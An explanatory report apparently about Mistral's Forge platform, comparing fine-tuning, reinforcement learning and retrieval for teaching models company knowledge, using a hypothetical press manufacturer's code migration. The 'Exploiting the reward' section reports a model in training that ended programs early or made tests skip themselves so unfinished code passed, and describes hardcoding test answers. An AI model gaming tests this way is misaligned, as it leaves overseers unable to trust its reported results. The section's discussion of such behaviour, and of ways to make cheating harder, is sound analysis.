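Mistral found that the online version matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO or supervised fine-tuning alone. It was particularly useful against answers that never end, because the software could automatically mark them as the losers. HTX and Mistral used the same method for Phoenix and reduced its rate of endless answers to 3.8%, though *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* doesn't give the earlier rate. Other developers refresh the pairs less often. The developers of Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model, first trained it on fixed pairs and then ran two rounds in which the latest model wrote 16 answers to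 each prompt (*Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024)).

For the manufacturer, the weak point is how the code translations are judged. An engineer comparing two of them on a screen may choose the tidier one and miss a wrong valve number in it. A reward model trained on those choices will also favour tidy code.

### Reinforcement learning from people and from tests

A common version of reinforcement learning maximises

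average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. It discourages large changes that the reward doesn't justify.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its score is used as the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model. With RLHF, the manufacturer can train on unlimited new translations after its engineers have judged a few thousand, but the reward model will miss the same kinds of errors they overlook.

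The software can also check each translation automatically by compiling the C++ program, running it on a simulated press and comparing its commands with those of the old routine. This requires no approved translation, so training can use all thirty thousand untranslated routines.

A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight translations of a routine, and each earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two pass, the average reward is 0.25. The passing translations score 0.75 above the average and become more likely, while the others score 0.25 below it and become less likely. Some versions also divide these differences by the spread of the rewards.

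If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would produce at least one passing translation in only 8% of groups of eight. At a success rate of 30%, it would do so in 94%. Developers therefore usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, so that some attempts succeed. For the same reason, Mistral removed very easy and very hard problems when it used GRPO on mathematics and code for the Ministral 3 reasoning models. In a second stage, which had no exact tests, a language model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met.

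Writing the tests may be the hardest part. Mistral AI's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes how Mistral helped a European energy operator move 40,000 lines of Fortran 77, an old scientific language, to C++. The program simulated underground reservoirs and had no test suite. The manufacturer could record what its old routines do under thousands of simulated conditions, but a correct translation would then have to reproduce any bugs in those routines.

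Reinforcement learning needs only small adapters. Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-1 LoRA adapters matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most about one bit, so the lab's example run of 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provided at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the model had 3 million weights, which is enough to store that information. Training still takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write hundreds or thousands of tokens for each bit.

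### Exploiting the reward

Training makes any behaviour that earns the reward more common, including behaviour the company never wanted. If the simulator always tests a routine with the same 20 pressure readings, a translation can get full marks by storing the 20 correct responses and ignoring every other reading, but it would fail on a real press.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described how a model being trained on programming tasks found ways to end a program before all the tests had run, or to make the tests skip themselves, so that unfinished code counted as correct. Flaws in the training environment made this possible, and the developers had to fix them. RLHF has a similar problem, in which answers become longer or more flattering because the reward model scores them highly.

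The manufacturer can make cheating harder by using new random readings for every attempt, running the tests where the translated program can't alter them, and having engineers read a sample of passing code. The KL term slows the drift towards cheating but doesn't reduce the reward for it. If the test score rises while engineers find more faults in the samples, the reward needs fixing before training continues.

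A reward can also fail to account for cases where the model should refuse to answer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned from examples to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Its score on a general mathematics test rose from 13% to 55%, but its ability to recognise true statements, which have no counterexample, fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning with a reward that handled abstention differently raised that ability to 66%, without any true statements in the training data. Two rewards applied to the same checkpoint and data gave results 33 percentage points apart. Some of the manufacturer's routines may be impossible to translate because they control parts that no longer exist. The manufacturer should give some credit for correctly refusing to translate these, because if a refusal scores zero, the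 same as a broken program, training won't teach the model to refuse.

### Forgetting

Two studies found that reinforcement learning damages a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (2025) showed that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy with a smaller divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same advantage across several tasks and model families, and attributed it mainly to training on the model's own outputs, not to the KL penalty.

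Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write translations that it already writes some of the time. Supervised fine-tuning makes it more likely to write the engineers' translations, however unlikely it was to write them before. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which supervised training on new data alone eventually eliminates the old behaviour, but including a share λ of training data that shows the old behaviour preserves it at exactly that share.

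Joshi and colleagues challenged the conclusion in November 2026, arguing that earlier comparisons had used supervised fine-tuning with settings that caused unnecessary forgetting. When they trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on older ones. In another experiment with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, well-chosen settings let supervised fine-tuning match GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Most of their work compares supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, another on-policy method, so they have less evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

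Their results suggest that much of the reported gap came from how researchers chose the settings. Reinforcement learning still looks like the safer default for a team that can't test many settings. A team that can test many should decide how much loss on older tasks it will accept, then choose the run with the best score on the new task within that limit, as in the manufacturer's release rule. Refusing harmful requests is one of the older abilities, so the tests should cover it too. Even with a basic fine-tuning interface, the customer can protect older abilities somewhat by adding general examples to the uploaded file. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that this technique, called replay, let developers use a high learning rate, and so finish sooner, with little forgetting.

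### Ericsson and the hedge fund

Ericsson's translation project with Codestral is similar to the manufacturer's. Salamanca told VentureBeat that the project turns the year-long manual migration into "something that's really more scalable and faster". She gave no figure for the new process and didn't say whether Mistral used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

Ericsson's announcement of the partnership confirms that it is working with Mistral on automatic translation of legacy code and is a design partner for the customization platform. The announcement doesn't mention Codestral or report any results. Two months after the Forge launch, Mistral AI's *Ericsson advances AI for telecom networks with Mistral* (2026) still referred to "initial work". Both companies therefore confirm the project, but Salamanca's description is the only evidence that it succeeded. The share of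 translated programs that pass Ericsson's tests and the hours engineers spend correcting them would show whether it did.

Even less is public about the hedge fund whose model Mistral trained against custom benchmarks. Salamanca said the model gave the fund "the competitive edge that was needed", but Mistral hasn't named the fund or published the benchmarks or scores. It also hasn't said whether the final test used problems that the model never saw in training. If it didn't, a high score could reflect memorised answers or an exploited reward. No published evidence links the model to better investment returns.

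Another investment firm, Bridgewater, has published measurements from a project that did not involve Mistral. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from June 2026, Bridgewater's researchers describe training an open Qwen model with 235 billion weights on six tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to an investor. On documents kept out of training, the model's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 84.7%. The best commercial model they tested reached 78.2% and cost almost 14 times as much per task.

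The jump of 40 points overstates the benefit of training, since commercial models also improved from about 50% to the mid-70s when experts wrote better instructions for them. A fairer comparison is with the best commercial model using those instructions, which made 21.8 errors per hundred documents against the trained model's 15.3. The labels mattered as much as the algorithm. Early versions did poorly because non-experts had mislabelled many documents, so the researchers trained a model on those labels and sent experts only the documents where its answer differed from the label. The account appears on the website of the company whose tool Bridgewater used, and it concerns sorting documents, not writing code in a private language, so it makes Mistral's hedge-fund story more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

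### How Forge differs from a fine-tuning interface

Forge includes the techniques that launch coverage contrasted it with. Mistral AI's product page, *Forge*, lists supervised fine-tuning, LoRA, DPO and RLHF. Mistral AI's description of its wider training services adds QLoRA, which saves more memory by combining LoRA with a compressed base model. A Forge customer may therefore end up with the same kind of adapter that a simpler service would produce.

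Forge offers more training methods than a basic interface and gives the customer more control. With an interface that accepts only pairs, the manufacturer could train only on its five thousand translations. With Forge, it could first continue pre-training on the private code, then fine-tune on the pairs, and finally use reinforcement learning, with its own simulator scoring the model's output. It could also set the learning rate and the share of replay data, and change the reward when the model exploits a flaw in it.

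Bridgewater's results suggest that this control can be valuable. Bridgewater's first attempt with standard GRPO reached 73.5%, and the rest of the improvement came from changing the recipe, including the order in which it trained the model on the six tasks. Removing any one of the main changes from the final recipe lowered the score by 3 to 12 points. But Bridgewater made those changes through Tinker, a hosted training interface, so a company that needs this much control doesn't necessarily need Forge.

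## What does retrieval do that training does not?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves a company's knowledge in documents and uses software to look it up for each question, whereas training puts that knowledge into a model's weights.

The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues' 2020 paper *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They combined a small language model with a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages, and trained the searching and writing parts together. Most company systems today connect a search index to a finished model.

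### From the archive to an answer

The software prepares the archive in advance by extracting the text from each file and splitting it into passages. Mistral's *Concepts*, a tutorial for its search software, uses passages of up to 5,048 characters, or roughly 800 words, with a short overlap between neighbours. A separate embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (usually 1,024) that represents its meaning. The index stores the vector with the text, file name and page number.

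When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too. The software then looks for passages whose vectors point in a similar direction, which it measures by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If vectors had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) would score 0. Comparing the question with every passage in a large archive is slow, so the index checks only promising candidates and occasionally misses a good match.

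Vector search can match "the ram is stuck" to a report about a seized slide, but it handles a fault code badly, because a code has little meaning apart from its exact characters. Keyword search has the opposite strengths. It scores passages by the question's words they contain, and rare words count for more. Hybrid search runs both and merges the two rankings, giving each passage the score

Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

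where the sum runs over the two lists. A passage that comes third in both scores 0.032, which beats one that comes first in one list and twentieth in the other, at 0.029.

Mistral's *Retrieval* describes two optional steps. A language model can rephrase the question before the search, and a reranker can reorder the results. A common kind of reranker reads the question and a passage together, which is more accurate than comparing vectors but too slow to run on a whole archive. Finally, the software puts the best passages into the model's input, with an instruction to answer from them and cite the file and page.

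Mistral's tutorial retrieves five passages per question. At four characters per token, five full passages add about 6,300 tokens to a question that may have only 50. If the manufacturer's thousand engineers each ask 20 questions a day, retrieval adds 126 million tokens a day, which would cost $126 at an assumed $1 per million. Shorter passages would be cheaper, but one might contain the fault code without the table that explains it.

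### Updates, sources and a replaceable model

Lewis and colleagues tested whether changing the index was enough to change a model's answers. They took 82 positions, such as president of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model about them with a copy of Wikipedia from each date, without retraining it in between. Its answers were correct for 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. With the copies swapped, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

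Retrieval can also supply facts that the model never learned reliably. Techzine reports that web search raised Mistral Large's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 23% to 75%, and Mistral Medium's from 22% to 82%. The test covers public facts, which are easier to find than most company knowledge.

The citation lets a technician open the manual and check the setting before touching the press. A model answering from its weights can also name a source, but it may have made up the reference. A retrieved source can be out of date. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026), a test of faults in company search systems, pairs the current version of each of 80 policies with a superseded one, and does not credit an answer just because an outdated document supports it. The manufacturer therefore has to remove old manuals from the index as well as add new ones. It also has to limit retrieval to the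 documents each employee is allowed to see.

Because the knowledge sits outside the language model, the manufacturer can replace that model and keep the archive, the index and most of the surrounding software. The embedding model is harder to replace, because vectors from different embedding models aren't comparable and the software would have to recompute the vector of every passage.

### When the search misses

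The model can't use a passage that the search didn't find. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) tests search with 500 questions about an imaginary software company and about 500,000 of its messages, tickets and documents, all generated by language models. With ten results per question, keyword search found 68% of the documents needed and vector search found 46%. Keyword search also did better on questions that avoided the documents' wording, finding 43% compared with 25%, although vector search should do best on those questions.

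Sun and colleagues suspect that embedding models, which learn mainly from public text, know too little company jargon. Mistral's *Introducing Search Toolkit* (2026) also warns that off-the-shelf search models tend to struggle with specialised terminology. The manufacturer should expect this problem too. However, Sun and colleagues didn't test hybrid search, and real archives are messier than generated ones. Both methods also found less as the collection grew from 5,000 documents to half a million, which is half the size of the manufacturer's collection.

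Vector search also has a mathematical limit, described by Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Suppose that any set of k documents out of n might be the right result for some question, and that the right documents must beat all others by at least 2γ in cosine similarity. The vectors then need at least this many numbers:

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

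C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. Each set needs its own question vector, these vectors must lie a certain distance apart, and a space with d dimensions can hold only a limited number of them. For a million documents and a γ of 0.1, sets of 10 need at least 52 numbers per vector, sets of 100 need 425, and sets of 1,000 need 3,296. The true requirement is higher. For pairs from about 100 documents, the formula gives 4, but Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 even when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers.

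No company asks for every possible combination of documents, so the formula alone doesn't show that vector search will fail in practice. But Weller and colleagues also built a deliberately difficult test from 50,000 short, simple profiles. Each question is about who likes a particular thing, and has two correct profiles. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their first 100 results, while keyword search was almost perfect. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms in a smaller version of the test, keyword search's score fell by more than 89%. Hybrid search is a sensible default because the two methods fail on different questions.

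### When finding passages isn't enough

Some answers are spread over more documents than a single search returns. If an engineer asks which presses had seal failures after a change of supplier, the answer may be in forty fault reports, and a search that returns five passages can't cover them all. Sun and colleagues included 20 questions that required every relevant document. Keyword search found 47% of those documents and vector search found 33%, and the model answered 40% of the questions correctly with either method.

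The model can also misuse the passages it receives. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 983 examples that combined complex instructions with irrelevant, missing or contradictory passages. Models met individual requirements up to 84% of the time, but only 27% of answers met all of them, which is what a company needs. Some gap is expected, because a model that meets each of seven independent requirements 84% of the time will meet all seven about 30% of the time.

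If the archive doesn't contain the answer, the model should report that. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) found that models recognised between 6% (o4-mini) and 64% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of unanswerable questions. Newer models may be better at this. GPT-5.4 recognised all 20 unanswerable questions in Sun and colleagues' test, whichever search method it used, though the sample is small and the two tests differ.

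The most important failure for the manufacturer's private language is that a model can have the right page and still fail to use it correctly. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tested this without search, by putting complete, correct descriptions of every function a programming task required in the prompt. The functions came from library versions the models had probably not seen in training. The models still left out necessary functions or called them incorrectly, and the documentation helped only to a limited extent.

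*Learning from Execution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies' private code libraries. Retrieval mainly helps a model identify which functions to use, and helps much less with using and combining them correctly. The model rereads the documentation for every task and never becomes familiar with the library. The two libraries in *To See is Not to Master* were for Python, a language every coding model knows well. With the manufacturer's language, the model would also have to work out the syntax.

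### Agents that search, read and check

In single-step retrieval, the software picks the passages before the model starts reasoning about the question. Since 2025, developers have increasingly let the model run the search. It reads the first results, identifies what is missing, and searches again or opens a document. Mistral's *Agentic Search* (2026) illustrates this with a question about total US defence spending in 1953, calculated from monthly figures. One search returned figures for only part of the year. An agent searched again, found a later bulletin covering all twelve months, read the page and added up the figures.

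*AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) gave general models tools to search an archive, find text within a document, open it at a chosen line and summarise what they had gathered. The system was tested on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings that average about 140 pages. Single-step retrieval answered 24% of the questions correctly. GPT-5-mini, using the tools and without any training on the filings, answered 92% correctly, 2 percentage points less than when it received the correct pages directly.

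The agent used an average of 115,000 tokens per question, compared with 15,000 for a single search. Answering all 20,000 of the manufacturer's daily questions this way would cost about $2,300 a day at the same assumed price. Suresh and colleagues recommend sending simple questions to single-step retrieval. If one question in ten went to the agent, the daily cost would be about $340.

Agents don't always beat a well-designed fixed pipeline. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with a pipeline that included query rewriting and reranking. The agent was better at rephrasing questions, but the pipeline's reranker was better at selecting documents. The agent searched again only 10% of the time when it had the chance, and about half the documents it got back were ones it had already retrieved. It used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline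 and took 1.5 times as long. This agent could only search or answer, not open a document and look around, which probably explains much of the difference from Microsoft's results.

The choice of search tool also affects accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' test, an agent that explored the files with basic text-search commands answered 61% of questions correctly, while a single keyword search with a proper index reached 69%. The agent gave more complete answers and was better at finding scattered documents, but it could take up to ten minutes per question. On FinanceBench, an agent limited to keyword tools scored only 33%.

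Longer inputs can also make up for a poor search. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles from the small version of their test, together with 1,000 questions, and it answered every question correctly. The best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the correct profiles in its first two results. The manufacturer could put a whole manual into the input, but not its whole archive. An input of a million tokens would hold a thousandth of the archive and cost $1 per question, or $20,000 a day. Long inputs are most useful once a search has narrowed the archive to a few documents.

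### Mistral sells retrieval too

Mistral released Search Toolkit as a public preview on 28 May 2026, ten weeks after launching Forge. It is an open-source framework for preparing documents, searching them and measuring search quality separately from answer quality. Measuring the two separately helps a company that sees a wrong answer tell whether to fix the search or the model. Mistral's developer documentation, *Search Toolkit*, says that language models "aren't trained on your private data" and that customers need a retrieval pipeline to ground answers in their documents.

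Agentic Search followed on 20 August. It adds tools for opening documents, moving through them and finding exact phrases, and Mistral stresses that they require no fine-tuning. The company published these scores for GLM-5.2, the model from Z.ai:

| Test | Single-step retrieval | Repeated search | Repeated search with document navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (150 questions) | 26.7% | 79.3% | 86.0% |
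| OfficeQA Pro (133 questions on US Treasury bulletins) | 6.3% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

Most of the improvement came from letting the model search more than once. It still got almost half of the OfficeQA questions wrong. Those questions involve scanned tables much like the ones in old press manuals. Mistral's Medium 3.5 gained less on OfficeQA, and the published figures imply a final score of about 29%.

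Mistral also advertises savings of up to a third in tokens and almost 40% in waiting time, measured at the 90th percentile. Both figures compare the full system with repeated search, not with single-step retrieval. On FinanceBench, the full system still took 71 seconds on average. Mistral's *Agentic Search* guide for developers recommends limiting the number of steps because each one adds time and tokens. Mistral tells customers that single-step retrieval is often enough for short documents and direct lookups.

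Mistral kept building search products after it began selling Forge, and it recommends them for the kind of company documents that Forge can train on. Its product line therefore doesn't support the idea that Forge makes retrieval obsolete.

### Tool connections or a custom model?

Retrieval is one of several ways to connect a general model to a company's systems. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a model query a database, search an archive or run a program. When Forge launched, VentureBeat asked why a company shouldn't connect the best available model this way and concentrate on organising its work.

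There is a good case for giving a general model tools instead of training it. The tools supply current information, and the company benefits from each new general model without repeating any training. Microsoft scored 92% on FinanceBench with an untrained agent, which shows how well one can do when the answers are in the documents. An agent can also test its work. For example, it could read the manual for the manufacturer's private language, write a routine, run it on a simulated press and correct the errors. Mistral also sells this approach, and in its announcement of new Studio features it tells customers to start with a model like Large 4 and connect it to their data and systems "through connectors and MCP servers".

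Salamanca replied that "no MCP server would ever solve" some customers' problems, because the model itself lacks the necessary ability. She added that agents need training too, for example to reason about a company's particular kinds of documents. Mistral claims in its launch announcement that custom models choose tools more precisely and complete long tasks more reliably.

Her first argument is plausible for the private language. *To See is Not to Master* shows that models can have all the documentation they need and still write incorrect code. But "ever" is too strong. *Learning from Execution* proposes a memory built from the results of running earlier code, which might make up for some of the missing familiarity. Later general models may also need less help. The argument is also weak for questions whose answers are stated plainly in a manual.

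Her point about agents has some support from people who build them around general models. Suresh and colleagues plan to use fine-tuning to make their agent's searches more efficient. That would train the agent in how to search, though, and wouldn't require putting the archive's contents into the weights. Neither Salamanca nor Mistral's announcement gives results comparing a general and a custom model using the same tools on the same company tasks.

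## Which method gives a model company knowledge most reliably?

Retrieval has the best record of any single method for answering questions about facts in documents. Training on the raw documents usually does badly. Training on many rewritten versions of them can match ordinary retrieval when the collection is small, and combining this training with retrieval tends to give the best scores. Company knowledge can also include using the company's vocabulary, following its procedures or performing a skill such as writing its private code, but there is much less evidence on these.

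### Three early results

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared retrieval with continued pre-training, under the name "unsupervised fine-tuning". Its 910 multiple-choice questions covered American events from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Each model either searched Wikipedia passages about the events or trained on them, with or without ten paraphrases of each.

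| Model | No new information | Retrieval | Training on passages | Training with paraphrases | Training with paraphrases, plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval scored much higher than training, and training the model first made retrieval work less well. The test favoured retrieval, though, because GPT-4 had written each question from a single passage in the search index, so one good search was enough to answer it. The trained models did better the more paraphrases their training text contained, and later researchers developed this idea much further.

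Yang, Song and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), using over 10,000 questions about events of 2024, designed to require several pieces of information. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% without help, 32.0% after continued pre-training and 65.4% with retrieval. Continued pre-training scored low partly because they trained only a small LoRA adapter, which suits raw text poorly. Supervised fine-tuning reached 81.3%, but that model had been trained on multiple-choice questions about the same events and only had to pick one of four options, so its score doesn't show that it could write a correct answer to an engineer's question.

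Supervised fine-tuning on new facts can also do harm. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions and answers about people, places and works. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than facts it already had some grasp of, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes on questions outside the training set. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

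accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of all training examples that are known facts the model has learned, and U is the share that are unknown facts it has learned. If half the examples are known and half are unknown, accuracy is 40.6% when the model has learned all the known ones, and falls to 36.4% when it has also learned all the unknown ones. The damage was worst after long training on unknown facts alone. After 50 passes, the model correctly answered only 56% of questions about facts it had reliably known, compared with 96% when training stopped early. Stopping early is only a partial solution because the model has learned few of the new facts by then.

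A model that has learned new facts becomes more likely to give their answers in unrelated contexts, which *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites as a likely reason for the damage. Later experiments suggest the harm is avoidable. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model new facts through long, varied texts, and its score on a separate set of questions recovered when they mixed in enough general text. Gekhman and colleagues' warning therefore applies best to the simplest approach, uploading a file of new facts as short questions and answers and training until the model has learned them all.

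The third early result came from changing the training text. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and concepts in each document, then wrote 455 million tokens about how pairs and triples of them were related. The number of combinations grows quickly, and a press manual with 50 such items would have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples to write about.

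Training Llama 3 8B on the new text raised its accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the original documents from 39.5% to 56.2%, whereas training on the original documents themselves lowered it. With retrieval, the model scored 60.4% without this training and 62.6% with it. Training alone therefore gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did, and combining the two added 2.2 points to retrieval's score. GPT-4, a much stronger general model, scored 51.3% from memory, below the trained Llama model, but 86.1% with the whole document in its input.

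### One rule, asked four ways

Suppose the press manufacturer's archive contains this sentence once: "Before replacing valve V12 on a Series 7 press, bleed the accumulator." The accumulator is a vessel that holds oil under pressure. A separate list of fault codes gives E31 as a worn V12. An engineer might need the rule in any of these situations:

| Question | What the model learns from the original sentence | A restatement that would help |
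|---|---|---|
| What should I do before I replace V12 on a Series 7? | The question follows the order of the rule, so the model may recall the answer | The same rule as an everyday question and answer |
| Which jobs require bleeding the accumulator? | To predict "accumulator" after "V12", but not "V12" after "accumulator" | A list of jobs that starts from the accumulator |
| My Series 7 shows E31. What do I do first? | Nothing about E31 | A repair guide that leads from the code to the valve to the accumulator |
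| V12 is already loose and the accumulator is full. Can I carry on? | The rule, but not the reason for it | An explanation of the danger, checked by an engineer |

Next-token training teaches a model to predict only forwards, so learning that A leads to B doesn't reliably teach it that B leads back to A, a problem researchers call the reversal curse. Repeating the same sentence doesn't help much. After a few passes, the model may give every word in it a probability of 0.99, which leaves an error of only 0.01 per token and almost nothing to correct. A restatement gives the model more to learn because it must predict the same fact from different words. According to Yang, Band and colleagues, a model needs hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. The public web has that many for popular facts, but there is only one for the rule about V12.

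Yang, Band and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of what rewriting can add. They treated items as points and stated relations as links between them, and assumed that the generator can connect two items if a chain of links leads from one to the other. If each item in a large collection has λ outgoing links on average, the share of pairs that the generator can eventually connect is roughly

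C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

C is about 34% with 1.5 links per item and about 63% with 2. So rewriting can make explicit many connections that no document states, such as the one between E31 and the accumulator, but it can't supply a fact that doesn't follow from the archive. If no document explains why the accumulator matters, the generator has to leave the explanation out or rely on its general knowledge, which may not fit this press.

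Retrieval avoids the problem of word order because the model reads the rule each time, but finding the rule can be difficult. The E31 question shares little wording with the rule, so the software has to find the fault list first and then search for V12. An agent can do that, but a single search may miss the rule.

### When training catches up with retrieval

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that training can match retrieval. The researchers first tested four existing ways to generate training text, including Yang, Band and colleagues' method, with up to 700 million tokens, and all four levelled off below retrieval. Results improved when they mixed rewritten documents with equal amounts of questions and explained answers, and when they had the generator write each document around a particular question. They then tested two 8-billion-weight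 models on three collections.

| Collection | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, stories and articles | Llama 3.1 | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| | Qwen3 | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth, medical documents | Llama 3.1 | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| | Qwen3 | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench, company filings | Llama 3.1 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| | Qwen3 | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

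Training beat retrieval in five of the six comparisons, mostly by small margins. Using both was best every time, scoring an average of 5.9 points higher than retrieval alone. In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues found that training their models made retrieval less accurate, so better training text seems to have reversed that result.

The comparison slightly favours training. Han and colleagues tried two learning rates for each trained model and reported the better score, which matters when the lead is a single point. The trained models had also practised answering questions, while the retrieval system used a model without that practice. The practice clearly helped. Adding questions about the medical documents to rewritten QuALITY stories produced better QuALITY scores than training on the rewritten stories alone. A fairer comparison would have used a retrieval model trained to answer questions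 from retrieved passages.

The retrieval system had a good embedding model and a reranker, but it searched only once. On FinanceBench, the Microsoft agent described earlier scored 92% using GPT-5-mini, with no training on the filings. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the two tests differ in some details, but a gap of more than 30 points suggests that a company with this kind of question should improve its search and its general model before it trains a small one.

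The collections were also small. QuALITY has about 1.6 million tokens and FinanceBench about 22 million, while the manufacturer's archive has a billion. Han and colleagues estimated that Qwen3 8B needs 142 synthetic tokens for every original token to match retrieval on QuALITY. They estimated 102 for the 14-billion-weight version and 813 for the 1.7-billion-weight version. If the ratio of 142 held for the manufacturer, it would need 142 billion synthetic tokens. Generating them with a 70-billion-weight model and training the 8-billion-weight model on them once would take about 18,500 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier, or about $56,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

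It's doubtful that the ratio would hold. Lin and colleagues found that a model recalled specific facts less well as they added more documents to its training. They had a model choose its own ways of studying each document, such as timelines, analogies and quizzes, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results. On questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia, the method compared well with others that used the same amount of generated text:

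- repeating the original documents: 15.9%
- paraphrasing them: 25.7%
- writing questions and answers: 47.9%
- letting the model choose how to study: 66.3%
- putting the right document in the untrained model's input: 65.9%

But those documents made up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues expanded the collection to 4 and 16 times its size, the score fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and adding much more general text. In their largest run, the documents behind the test questions made up only 2.5% of the training steps. So a model can still learn a large collection, but the training required is closer to full-scale continued pre-training than to a quick fine-tuning job.

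In the same study, the best trained model, answering from memory, scored lower on FinanceBench than an untrained model given the right document. On questions that only required finding information, the scores were 66.2% and 84.7%. On all the questions, including those that required calculation and reasoning, they were 26.8% and 44.4%. Real retrieval would do somewhat worse than the untrained model did here, because a search can miss the right document.

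### Retrieving documents the model has already seen

A model can use a passage better when it is in the input, even if the model was trained on it, so a company that trains a model on its archive may still benefit from a search index. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case. It trained models of 30 million to 3 billion weights from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then gave them search indexes of different sizes. Some indexes held new text and others held text from the model's own training data. For the larger models, searching their training text gave 72–92% of the benefit of searching new text.

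The design also measures training text and searchable text on the same scale, so the benefit of an extra token can be compared between the two. Most of the benefit of a bigger index came early, with a median of 91% of the largest gain reached at one token per model weight. The tests covered general knowledge and science, where many web pages can help with a question such as how photosynthesis works. The manufacturer's rule about V12 is in only one sentence of its archive, so the early gains aren't a reason to leave documents out.

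Singh and colleagues also found that the choice of measure can change which models appear to benefit most from retrieval. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more in small models with less training, but improved the accuracy of the final choice more in larger models with more training. A company should therefore compare methods on finished answers from the model it plans to use, not on the loss of a small trial model.

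Other papers also support search as a substitute for stored facts that takes less compute than further training. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports that retrieval improved scores on a broad knowledge test about as much as a large increase in pre-training compute. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a smaller model with search clearly beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. The AliceAI developers still train for broad factual knowledge, partly because a model with knowledge of a field writes better search queries.

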